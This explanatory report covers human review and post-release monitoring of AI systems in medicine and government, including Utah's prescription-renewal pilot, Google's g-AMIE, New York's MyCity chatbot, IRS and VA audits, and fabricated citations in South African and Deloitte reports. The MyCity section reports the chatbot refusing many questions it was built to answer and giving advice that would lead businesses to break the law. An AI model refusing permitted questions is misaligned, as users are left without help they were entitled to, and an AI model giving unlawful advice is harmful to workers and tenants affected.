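A person should read an answer when the expected saving from a review exceeds its cost. The expected saving is the probability that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate and the cost of a wrong answer. If a review costs £2, a wrong answer costs £40 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, staff should read any answer whose probability of being correct is below about 93%. If a wrong answer costs £4,000, as a wrong drug dose easily might, they should read almost every answer. A hospital therefore needs different thresholds for different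 topics.

This rule works only if the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about 93% of the answers scored at 93% are correct. *GLiDE* (2026) notes that the scores have to be calibrated for the population the system is used on.

The organisation should also measure the error rate on data it did not use to choose the threshold. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that chose which medical claims had enough support to include in an answer. Of the critical claims it chose, 1.0% lacked support on development data, but 2.6% did on test data.

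The curve also leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. In the example, staff read 1,000 answers, and 90 of them are still wrong when sent. The error rate is 9% for reviewed answers and 2.2% for unread ones, so a label such as "checked by a clinician" would mark the less reliable group.

### Confidence-based escalation in medicine

The best recent results come from tasks with a small set of possible answers. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a model for interpreting biomedical evidence answered 92.7% of 1,218 prompts correctly. When the most confident answers were accepted first, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.3%, averaged over every possible level of coverage (the share of answers accepted). It would have been about 7.3% if the confidence scores had been useless and 0.3% if they had ranked the answers perfectly.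 A reviewer could therefore have accepted many of the confident answers unread at little risk.

The study also tested sending the least confident answers to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, instead of to a person. Gemma answered only 87.5% of the prompts correctly, and the study does not report that the combination beat the small model alone. Escalation helps only if the person or model receiving the difficult cases handles them better than the small model does.

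Better selection of answers can reduce errors without adding to reviewers' workload. In the study of medical claims, a simple support threshold and a fuller set of criteria each let through 95.9% of the critical claims in the test data. Of the claims let through, 4.9% lacked support under the simple threshold, compared with 2.6% under the fuller criteria. These rates come from approximate labels, not a full expert review.

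*CURA* (2026) measures workload in a way that hospitals may find easier to use. It plots how many events, such as deaths, a risk-prediction model misses per 1,000 patients against the share of patients the model handles without a clinician. Its method missed fewer events than the alternatives over most of that range. It also reports "false reassurance", the rate at which a model confidently classes high-risk patients as safe. A clinician would never see these patients if only low-confidence cases were escalated.

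Confidence scores that work on one kind of question may do much worse on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers to general multiple-choice questions and used the results as confidence scores. On a set of science questions, the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence were set aside. For Qwen-7B, a small model, the error rate among the remaining answers was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with a standard score based on word probabilities. On questions that test truthfulness, at the same cutoff, self-checking lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a different probability score lowered it to 37.5%. According to the study, self-checking can do harm if it gives wrong answers more confidence than correct ones.

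Some measures of success can also be misleading. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines risk reduction as the percentage fall in the number of wrong predictions accepted automatically. Sending a random 30% of cases to doctors would give a risk reduction of about 30%, even though random selection is no better than chance at finding wrong predictions. The study also reports coverage and accuracy among accepted cases, which would reveal this problem.

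These curves show how many cases would reach a person, but not how long the person would take or how many errors they would correct. A hospital would need to measure both before relying on a calculation like the one above.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

The US state of Utah is testing a plan that begins with full review and later moves to random sampling. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the chatbot to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to change a dose, start a new drug or handle controlled substances.

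A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It must pass the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the database shows a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also request a doctor's review. These rules apply in all three phases:

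| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract requires the first phase to cover 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in a medical journal, gives the same figure. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would make the first phase much larger.

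The contract lists benchmarks for each phase, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. Utah did set them for a second trial, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion's software must also hand over any case with signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

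In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software sent the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of the clinical escalations were too cautious.

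The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it. The 97% figure is also one-sided, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, and so could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have a second doctor review some of the renewals that the first had approved.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might have had no way to notice. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the trial should require access to patients' existing health records. Those records would give reviewers evidence that didn't come from the chatbot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, lists better record-access requirements among the later changes.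 The state also arranged independent validation of the data, clarified liability and removed one drug from the list of 192.

According to the same presentation, the doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring for routine cases, but doctors who see a recommendation before judging it may defer to it. Even the higher agreement figure, 97%, is below Legion's 98% standard, though the two trials cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

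*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its software and doctors as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. It had no firm conclusions about performance and no robust evidence of benefits.

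The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the trial's suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. This defence is reasonable for phase one but does not apply to the later phases, when the pharmacy will receive renewals before any doctor sees them.

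Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. If the state has agreed to that, it has relaxed the contract considerably. The wider programme has also grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists trials by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large Utah health systems have signed on.

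### What 250 reviews can show

Even a perfect record in phase one would leave room for a fair number of errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 independent cases is (1 − p)^250. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect record still allows at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2%

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit. At an error rate of 1.2%, about 120 of 10,000 automated renewals would be wrong. If there were no errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

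This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 40%, as in the example where reviewers read everything, the true error rate could be about 3% even if they found no errors in 250 cases. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250, who may have been unusually healthy or comfortable with technology.

The difference between 250 patients in total and 250 prescriptions per drug class also matters. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. Split evenly over nine classes, 250 patients would be about 28 per class, and finding no errors among 28 patients could still occur with a true error rate of about 10% in that class. The list includes both blood thinners and vitamins, so an average across all classes could hide a dangerous error rate in one.

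Legion's numerical targets make failure easier to identify but leave similar uncertainty. Its software could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the second stage's 1,000 requests would lower that upper limit to about 1.6%.

The results also apply only to the version that the doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since reviewers had found some escalations too cautious. The system would then automatically renew some prescriptions that the current version escalates as doubtful, and the error rate for those is likely to be higher. The state would need a new sample of those cases to measure it.

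### Google's medical interviewer with delayed advice

Another option is to automate the conversation and have a physician review all the advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. It asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give a personal diagnosis or recommend treatment. A guardrail checks each message before the patient sees it and can send it back for revision up to three times.

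After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician sees these next to the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this review at any convenient time, and the patient receives no advice until it is done.

The researchers tested the system with 60 scripted scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and another group of physicians rated the results.

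| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The researchers designed the guardrail specifically to block personal advice, but it failed in 6 of the 60 interviews. g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, while the two human groups asked about 40% and 52%. The reviewing physician could see the transcript, but would have to notice a missing question and ask for a follow-up.

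Requiring a physician's approval kept a physician responsible for g-AMIE's advice, but it did not clearly improve the diagnoses in this test. The raters judged that the physicians' edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. They considered the physician's final decision appropriate in only half of the cases, and mostly objected to how the physician had edited the notes.

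Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle about two thirds more patients while still approving all the advice. The saving is a rough estimate because the two times come from separate experiments.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not reproduce normal practice and probably underestimated the clinicians. Doctors and nurses rarely interview patients by text while avoiding any advice, and those in the study had no experience working this way. The patients were actors with scripted conditions, so the study cannot show how often the physicians would miss a dangerous error in a real patient's case.

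## Checking accuracy after release

A test before launch measures one version of a system on one set of questions at one time. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply, so an organisation has to keep measuring accuracy after it releases the system.

### Why a tested system can become less reliable

When rules change, both a chatbot's answers and the stored tests used to check them can go out of date. Since February 2024, New York City businesses have had to post the full price of an item, including any credit card surcharge. When Entrepreneur magazine asked the city's MyCity chatbot about this later that year, it answered that businesses did not have to. A test would have marked that answer as correct if nobody had updated the expected answer after the rule changed.

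The supplier or the organisation may also change the software. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital network, gives its staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the tool had no web search during the review, but the department has since reported that it is on. A test of the earlier version could not have shown how well the tool chooses between webpages.

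Users may start asking new kinds of questions. New York launched its chatbot in 2023 to answer questions from business owners, and in March 2025 expanded it to cover general city services. A good score on questions about business licences would have been weak evidence that the chatbot could answer questions about childcare accurately.

Finally, a model can give different answers to the same question even if nothing has changed, because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the MyCity chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information on that, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Wording also affected the answers, as a question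 about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" got a useful answer, but one for a "kid 5 year old" did not.

This variation affects what a test score means. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of test questions correctly. One always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, so staff can find those questions and correct the cause. The other has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked. It will probably answer a question correctly if staff ask it once, but if they ask it five times, there is a 41% chance that at least one answer will be wrong. Evaluators therefore need to repeat questions to tell the two chatbots apart.

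### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, measured this kind of variation in 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the first results, for which the team graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

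The team used five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions. To count as consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer when the team asked at different times and in different ways.

Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the study covered five models. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026 on what appears to be the same study, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

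Full Fact found that many of the answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. Despite the report's title, answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Outside testers found similar omissions in GOV.UK Chat.

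Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. That is enough to measure how often an answer changes, but it covers only 22 questions. Like CitizenQuery-UK, the benchmark tests general chatbots, not a public service that limits its sources.

### A monitoring loop

An organisation can look for these changes with a loop of six steps:

1. **Sampling.** Software selects released answers at random. It stores each one with the question, the date, the model version and the passages the search returned.
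2. **Grading.** Experts compare the answers with the rules now in force, and record how serious each error is.
3. **Error reports.** Users, front-line staff and outside testers report errors that the sample missed.
4. **Correction.** Staff trace each error to its cause, such as an old page, a failed search or a mistake by the model, and fix it.
5. **Retesting.** Staff repeat the failed question several times in different wordings. They also repeat questions that the system used to answer correctly, because a fix for one answer can spoil another.
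6. **Notification.** Staff search the stored answers for the same error and tell the people who received it.

If the heating grant page still gives an old rate, experts have to grade answers against the current rate. Once they find the error, they can remove the page, ask the model about the grant again, and search for every answer that used the page after the rate changed.

The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose a chatbot had an error rate of 10% at launch and experts grade 200 random answers a week. If the rate hasn't changed, they should expect about 20 errors a week and would see 29 or more in fewer than 3% of weeks, so 29 is a reasonable point at which to investigate. If the rate rose to 15%, they would see that many in about 60% of weeks. With only 50 answers a week and a similarly strict limit of 10 errors, they would detect the same rise in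 about 21% of weeks.

Even a sample of 200 answers may not reveal a fault in one topic. If 1% of questions concern the heating grant, the sample will contain about two of them, and getting both wrong would add only about one percentage point to the overall error rate. The organisation can keep test questions for each important rule and run them again whenever the rule, the page or the model changes. Live monitoring like GOV.UK Chat's can help find individual errors, but the organisation cannot work out an error rate from the flagged answers alone.

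With a public chatbot, notifying users is the hardest step because the operator may not know who they are. The operator can still show a correction to people who return, or publish one on the page the chatbot used. A hospital usually knows which patient received a reply, so it has less excuse for fixing an error without telling the patient.

### MyCity from 2024 to its removal

New York's chatbot had some of these steps, but they did not make it dependable. In 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave business owners advice that would lead them to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) gives several examples. The chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal Section 8 rent vouchers. It also told businesses they could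 refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had said of a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). But the city kept MyCity online after the reporters published their findings, and Eric Adams, then mayor, promised to fix it.

The first visible change was to the warning, which had stated that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to THE CITY (2024), the new version was more prominent and called the chatbot "a beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". It told users not to treat the answers as legal advice and to check them against the links provided. The new warning left more of the checking to users, but it could not correct the chatbot's answers about tips.

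The city also improved some answers and, The Markup reports, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. By the summer of 2025, many of the known faults were refusals. The chatbot told users it had no information on rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance, all of which it should have covered. The city's technology office reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23.

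The office still claimed that more than 95% of its responses were accurate and that it produced almost no hallucinations. The Comptroller's auditors disputed the calculation. The office had divided by the number of prompts in one of its records instead of the number of questions users asked. Dividing by the number of questions would have put weekly accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%. The claimed rate also left out responses that the office had labelled "Room for Improvement".

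Even the lower range depends on the office's own grading, which the auditors had reason to doubt. The office's August report recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found some by asking the same question twice. When they recommended structured testing for such flaws, the office said it already did this and gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called MyCity's chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice on its page that the beta test had ended. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

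### What ratings and complaints miss

MyCity's users could rate answers with a thumbs up or down. In July and August 2025, they asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The Comptroller stressed that 71% of the ratings were negative. The technology office preferred to report negative ratings as a share of all responses, which was about 2.25%.

The Comptroller was right that users who leave no rating are not necessarily satisfied. But they may differ from those who do, so the 71% can't be generalized to all users. Based on the 70 ratings alone, the share of responses that left users unhappy could be anywhere from about 2% to 99%.

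Users can report only the errors they recognise, and most ask because they do not know the rule. This is the main problem with user feedback, and a higher response rate would not solve it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers and users recognise 100 of them. If 3% of those users leave a rating, which is about MyCity's overall rate, the organisation will receive three reports. If a fifth of those users complained, it would still receive only 20.

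Ratings are also more likely to reveal some kinds of error than others. Users notice refusals and find them annoying, but an employer who is wrongly told that he may keep part of his workers' tips might be pleased with the answer. The workers who lose the money never see the conversation, so they can't rate it. A chatbot that refused the question instead would be safer, but its ratings might fall.

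Complaints have the same limits and usually arrive later, when the consequences appear. They still help to find individual faults, but fewer complaints could mean that the answers have improved, that fewer people are using the system, or that the remaining errors are harder to notice.

### The IRS audit

An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows how an organisation can collect a great deal of data without learning whether its answers are right. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), covers an automated chatbot and a live chat with IRS staff. Both services are for people who owe tax or have not filed a return.

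The chatbot gave prewritten responses on fixed topics, and IRS officials confirmed that it used no generative AI. The audit is therefore evidence about monitoring, but not about how often language models hallucinate.

The auditors reviewed statistical reports from February 2023 to December 2024, read transcripts from 40 employees, and tried the chatbot in March 2025. They found that the IRS had not assessed how accurate or effective the chatbot and live chat were, and had no performance measures for either. The IRS had nevertheless made the live chat permanent in June 2025.

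Some of the statistics were impossible. The system allowed each member of staff to handle no more than three chats at once, but 193 of more than 16,000 records showed between 4 and 603. IRS technicians thought that staff might have left finished chats open, which would have inflated the figures. The reports also contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew that these totals did not match but had not investigated.

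Even if the figures had been correct, they would not have measured accuracy. The IRS counted a chat as resolved if the staff member had dealt with the question or referred the taxpayer to another part of the agency, so a chat that gave the taxpayer a wrong answer could still count as resolved.

The auditors learned more by using the chatbot. Of the 206 paths they followed through its menus, 29 (14%) had responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a tax form without instructions. They also typed in 53 search terms, and 44 (83%) produced an inadequate response or none. Searching for "Debit Card" only brought back the opening menu, and some terms returned computer code. These rates cover only what the auditors tried, which may differ from what taxpayers usually ask.

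At the end of a session, the chatbot asked two questions about whether its information had been helpful. It then told users that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they did not collect or review the answers.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had fixed the links and inadequate responses, and had started reviewing live-chat staff, with the reviews counting towards their appraisals. On measurement, it plans only to "identify potential performance measures" and then make recommendations, which does not commit it to measuring accuracy.

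A chatbot with prewritten responses is easier to monitor than a generative one because testers can work through its menus and read its responses. A generative chatbot has no fixed set of responses to check, so its answers need to be randomly sampled. The IRS had not set up random sampling even for its simpler chatbot.

### Untraceable AI text at Veterans Affairs

The main obstacle in the VA's hospitals was that nobody could tell which records contained AI-written text. Staff could use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, with patients' information and could copy the output into medical records. The VA did not know how widely they did this. Inspectors found 135 prompts in one application for sharing prompts. Of these, 79 were clinical, and most of the clinical ones were for drafting notes.

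The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 memo, warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The full review in June found that the VA also had no label for AI-written records. If a tool had begun leaving out allergies after an update, the VA could not have searched for the affected notes or told the patients.

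The inspectors then searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff might classify a report by the harm to the patient without knowing that a chat tool had helped to write the note. In Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written notes, which the review cites, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Unless VA clinicians caught every such error, some probably reached patients' records.

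In 2025, the National Center for Patient Safety, the VA office responsible for this work, asked to add AI to the list of causes in the reporting system, but the request did not receive a formal decision. After the January memo, the VA brought the centre into its AI oversight and planned a new category for AI and training on how to report such events. The VA fully accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations, accepted the third in principle, and set April 2027 as the target for all three.

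A new category will help only when the person filing the report suspects that AI was involved. A label on the note would be more useful, because the VA could then sample AI-written notes at random and have clinicians grade them. The VA's plans include "transparency mechanisms", which could cover such a label.

### What US federal policy requires

The main federal policy is an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, which requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI and manage their risks. According to the June review, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, health and safety. The memorandum's examples of high-impact uses include diagnosis and treatment.

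Agencies must take minimum steps for these uses. At the VA, they include:

- testing before deployment and an assessment of the AI's likely impact;
- continuing monitoring of performance and possible harm;
- training for staff, with human oversight and accountability;
- remedies or appeals for people affected, and consultation with users and the public.

The VA applied these steps to its AI scribe but not to the chat tools, even though staff also used them to draft notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record.

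Agencies can interpret "principal basis" differently. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to analyse interviews and documents, and judged that this use was not high-impact because staff checked the output and did not base decisions mainly on it. A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note could make the same argument. But if reviewers miss as many errors as they did in the experiments on drafted replies, the AI's text may determine what happens to the patient even when a clinician has signed it.

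The memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back innovation. One VA leader took the guidance to mean they should "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors replied that the memorandum also requires precautions in proportion to the expected risk.

Circular A-11, also from the Office of Management and Budget, sets separate rules for customer service. It requires agencies to survey the users of designated services and act on the results. TIGTA found that the IRS was not meeting this requirement for its chat services. Meeting it would give the IRS better data on satisfaction, but taxpayers still could not report errors they had not recognised.

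The VA's list of steps does not include a minimum accuracy, a sample size or a duty to notify people who received a wrong answer. The right to a remedy or appeal partly serves the same purpose as notification, but it helps only those who find out that the answer was wrong.

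## Official documents and government statements

Readers have less reason to doubt a text published under a government's name. Some GOV.UK users, for example, dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the brand. Lawyers, journalists and other officials copy from official documents, and chatbots that use them as approved sources may repeat their errors.

People also act on official statements, but they cannot always hold the government to them. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed the outdated rule that Navy staff gave him and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that wrong official advice could not entitle him to money that the law did not grant. A company may have less protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate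 a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed.

Corrections to a published document usually come after people have read, downloaded and quoted it. In the two cases below, outsiders found invented references that the official reviews had missed.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy whose reference list included sources that did not exist. Cabinet had approved the draft for public comment, and it appeared in the Government Gazette, the official record, on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The public had until 10 June to respond.

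News24 discovered that several academic journals cited in South Africa's draft AI policy were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem after an internal inquiry and announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, 16 days after publication. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

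The minister said "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. His inference is reasonable, because language models are known to invent references, but it is weaker evidence than an account from the person who compiled the list.

*'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) quotes Malatsi's later admission in its title. Ministers in a Cabinet meeting could hardly be expected to look up journal articles. Their approval allowed the policy to go out for comment, but a reader could easily have assumed that someone had also checked its evidence.

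The formal correction was slow. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported Cabinet's agreement to the withdrawal on 5 June, and the notice appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, two days after the comment deadline. Someone who followed only the Gazette could have spent the whole consultation period preparing a response to a policy the minister had already abandoned.

The South African government withdrew its entire draft AI policy instead of replacing the false references. The public will not see a new version before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Failing to check the references therefore contributed to a delay of at least 11 months.

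### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Australian case is better documented because government departments released their correspondence with the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

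In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte admitted using AI. DEWR had agreed to one use, analysing the system's computer code with a tool based on ChatGPT. But before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations and format them according to a style guide.

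The models produced false references even though, according to Deloitte, the team had given the tools its complete source list along with the draft citations. This happened on tasks that look low-risk, since the team was not asking a model to do research.

Deloitte had trained the team to review all AI output against the source materials. According to the letter, somebody reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

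Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the remaining errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had raised. Emails released by DEWR show what was on it:

- The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles.
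- It cited a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist.
- It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, in support of a point about designing the system in separate modules. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive, which cites the Associated Press. Storyboard18 wrongly described the case itself, *Deanna Amato v Commonwealth*, as fabricated. Deloitte's letter gives the case's Federal Court file number, and the firm corrected its summary of the case instead of removing it.

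Deloitte and DEWR disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had advised DEWR of the "nature and cause" of the errors. In a letter of 8 September, DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had apologised but had never told her department that AI was the cause. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

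Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September. The firm had changed footnotes and the reference list, revised the summary of the Amato case, and edited for grammar and clarity, but it stood by all its findings and recommendations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the page that carries the new version, describes the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte also sent the department marked-up copies showing every change, in an email headed "Not for distribution".

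The corrected report also disclosed some use of AI, but Deloitte's covering letter mentions only the agreed tool for analysing code, which had not caused the false citations. A reader of this disclosure could learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not that a different use of it had caused those errors.

DEWR demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had done so, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. The refund was about 22% of the contract's value. The officials also said they had learned of the errors from the media.

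Deloitte may be right that its main findings survive, since much of the review examined computer code, and a false footnote does not change what the code does. But Deloitte also cited references to support the report's arguments about law and policy. If those arguments depend on the references, and it is unclear why else Deloitte would cite them, replacing a false reference is not enough unless someone also checks that the new source supports the argument.

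### What a citation lookup can find

A citation lookup searches library catalogues and journal databases for each reference and compares the author, title, year and page numbers. It would have caught some of Deloitte's errors but not all of them:

| Error | Would a lookup catch it? | What a person would still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Books or articles that do not exist | Yes | Find a real source or remove the claim |
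| A real article under the wrong title | Yes, if it compares titles | Confirm which article the writer meant |
| A real article that does not support the claim | No | Read the article |
| An invented court quotation | No, but a search of the judgment's text would | Check that any replacement is in context |
| A faulty summary of a court case | No | Read the judgment |

The Carney reference had the wrong title, and the article did not support the report's point. A lookup would have found the journal issue and supplied the correct title, but the reference would then have looked sound, which could have hidden the second fault. The same problem could arise if staff replace an invented book with a real one on the same subject without reading it.

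Lookups also produce errors. A loose search for one of Crawford's supposed books might match a blog post with a similar title, and a strict search might reject a real government report that no database lists. A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is invented, so staff should still look for it.

Software can look up every reference, which is much safer than having a person spot-check a few. Suppose a list of 100 references includes 5 invented ones, and a reviewer looks up 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one invented reference is:

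1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

The reviewer would have to look up 45 references to raise that chance to 95%. If software looks up all 100, the reviewer can spend the time reading the sources behind the most important claims, since a lookup cannot show whether a source supports a claim. Outsiders found the false references in both countries without access to internal files, so the two governments could have found them before publication.

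### America.gov's first two days

Reporters asked whether the US government would let its chatbot, America.gov, keep giving correct answers. President Donald Trump launched it on 29 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration runs it. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions from about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages behind each answer.

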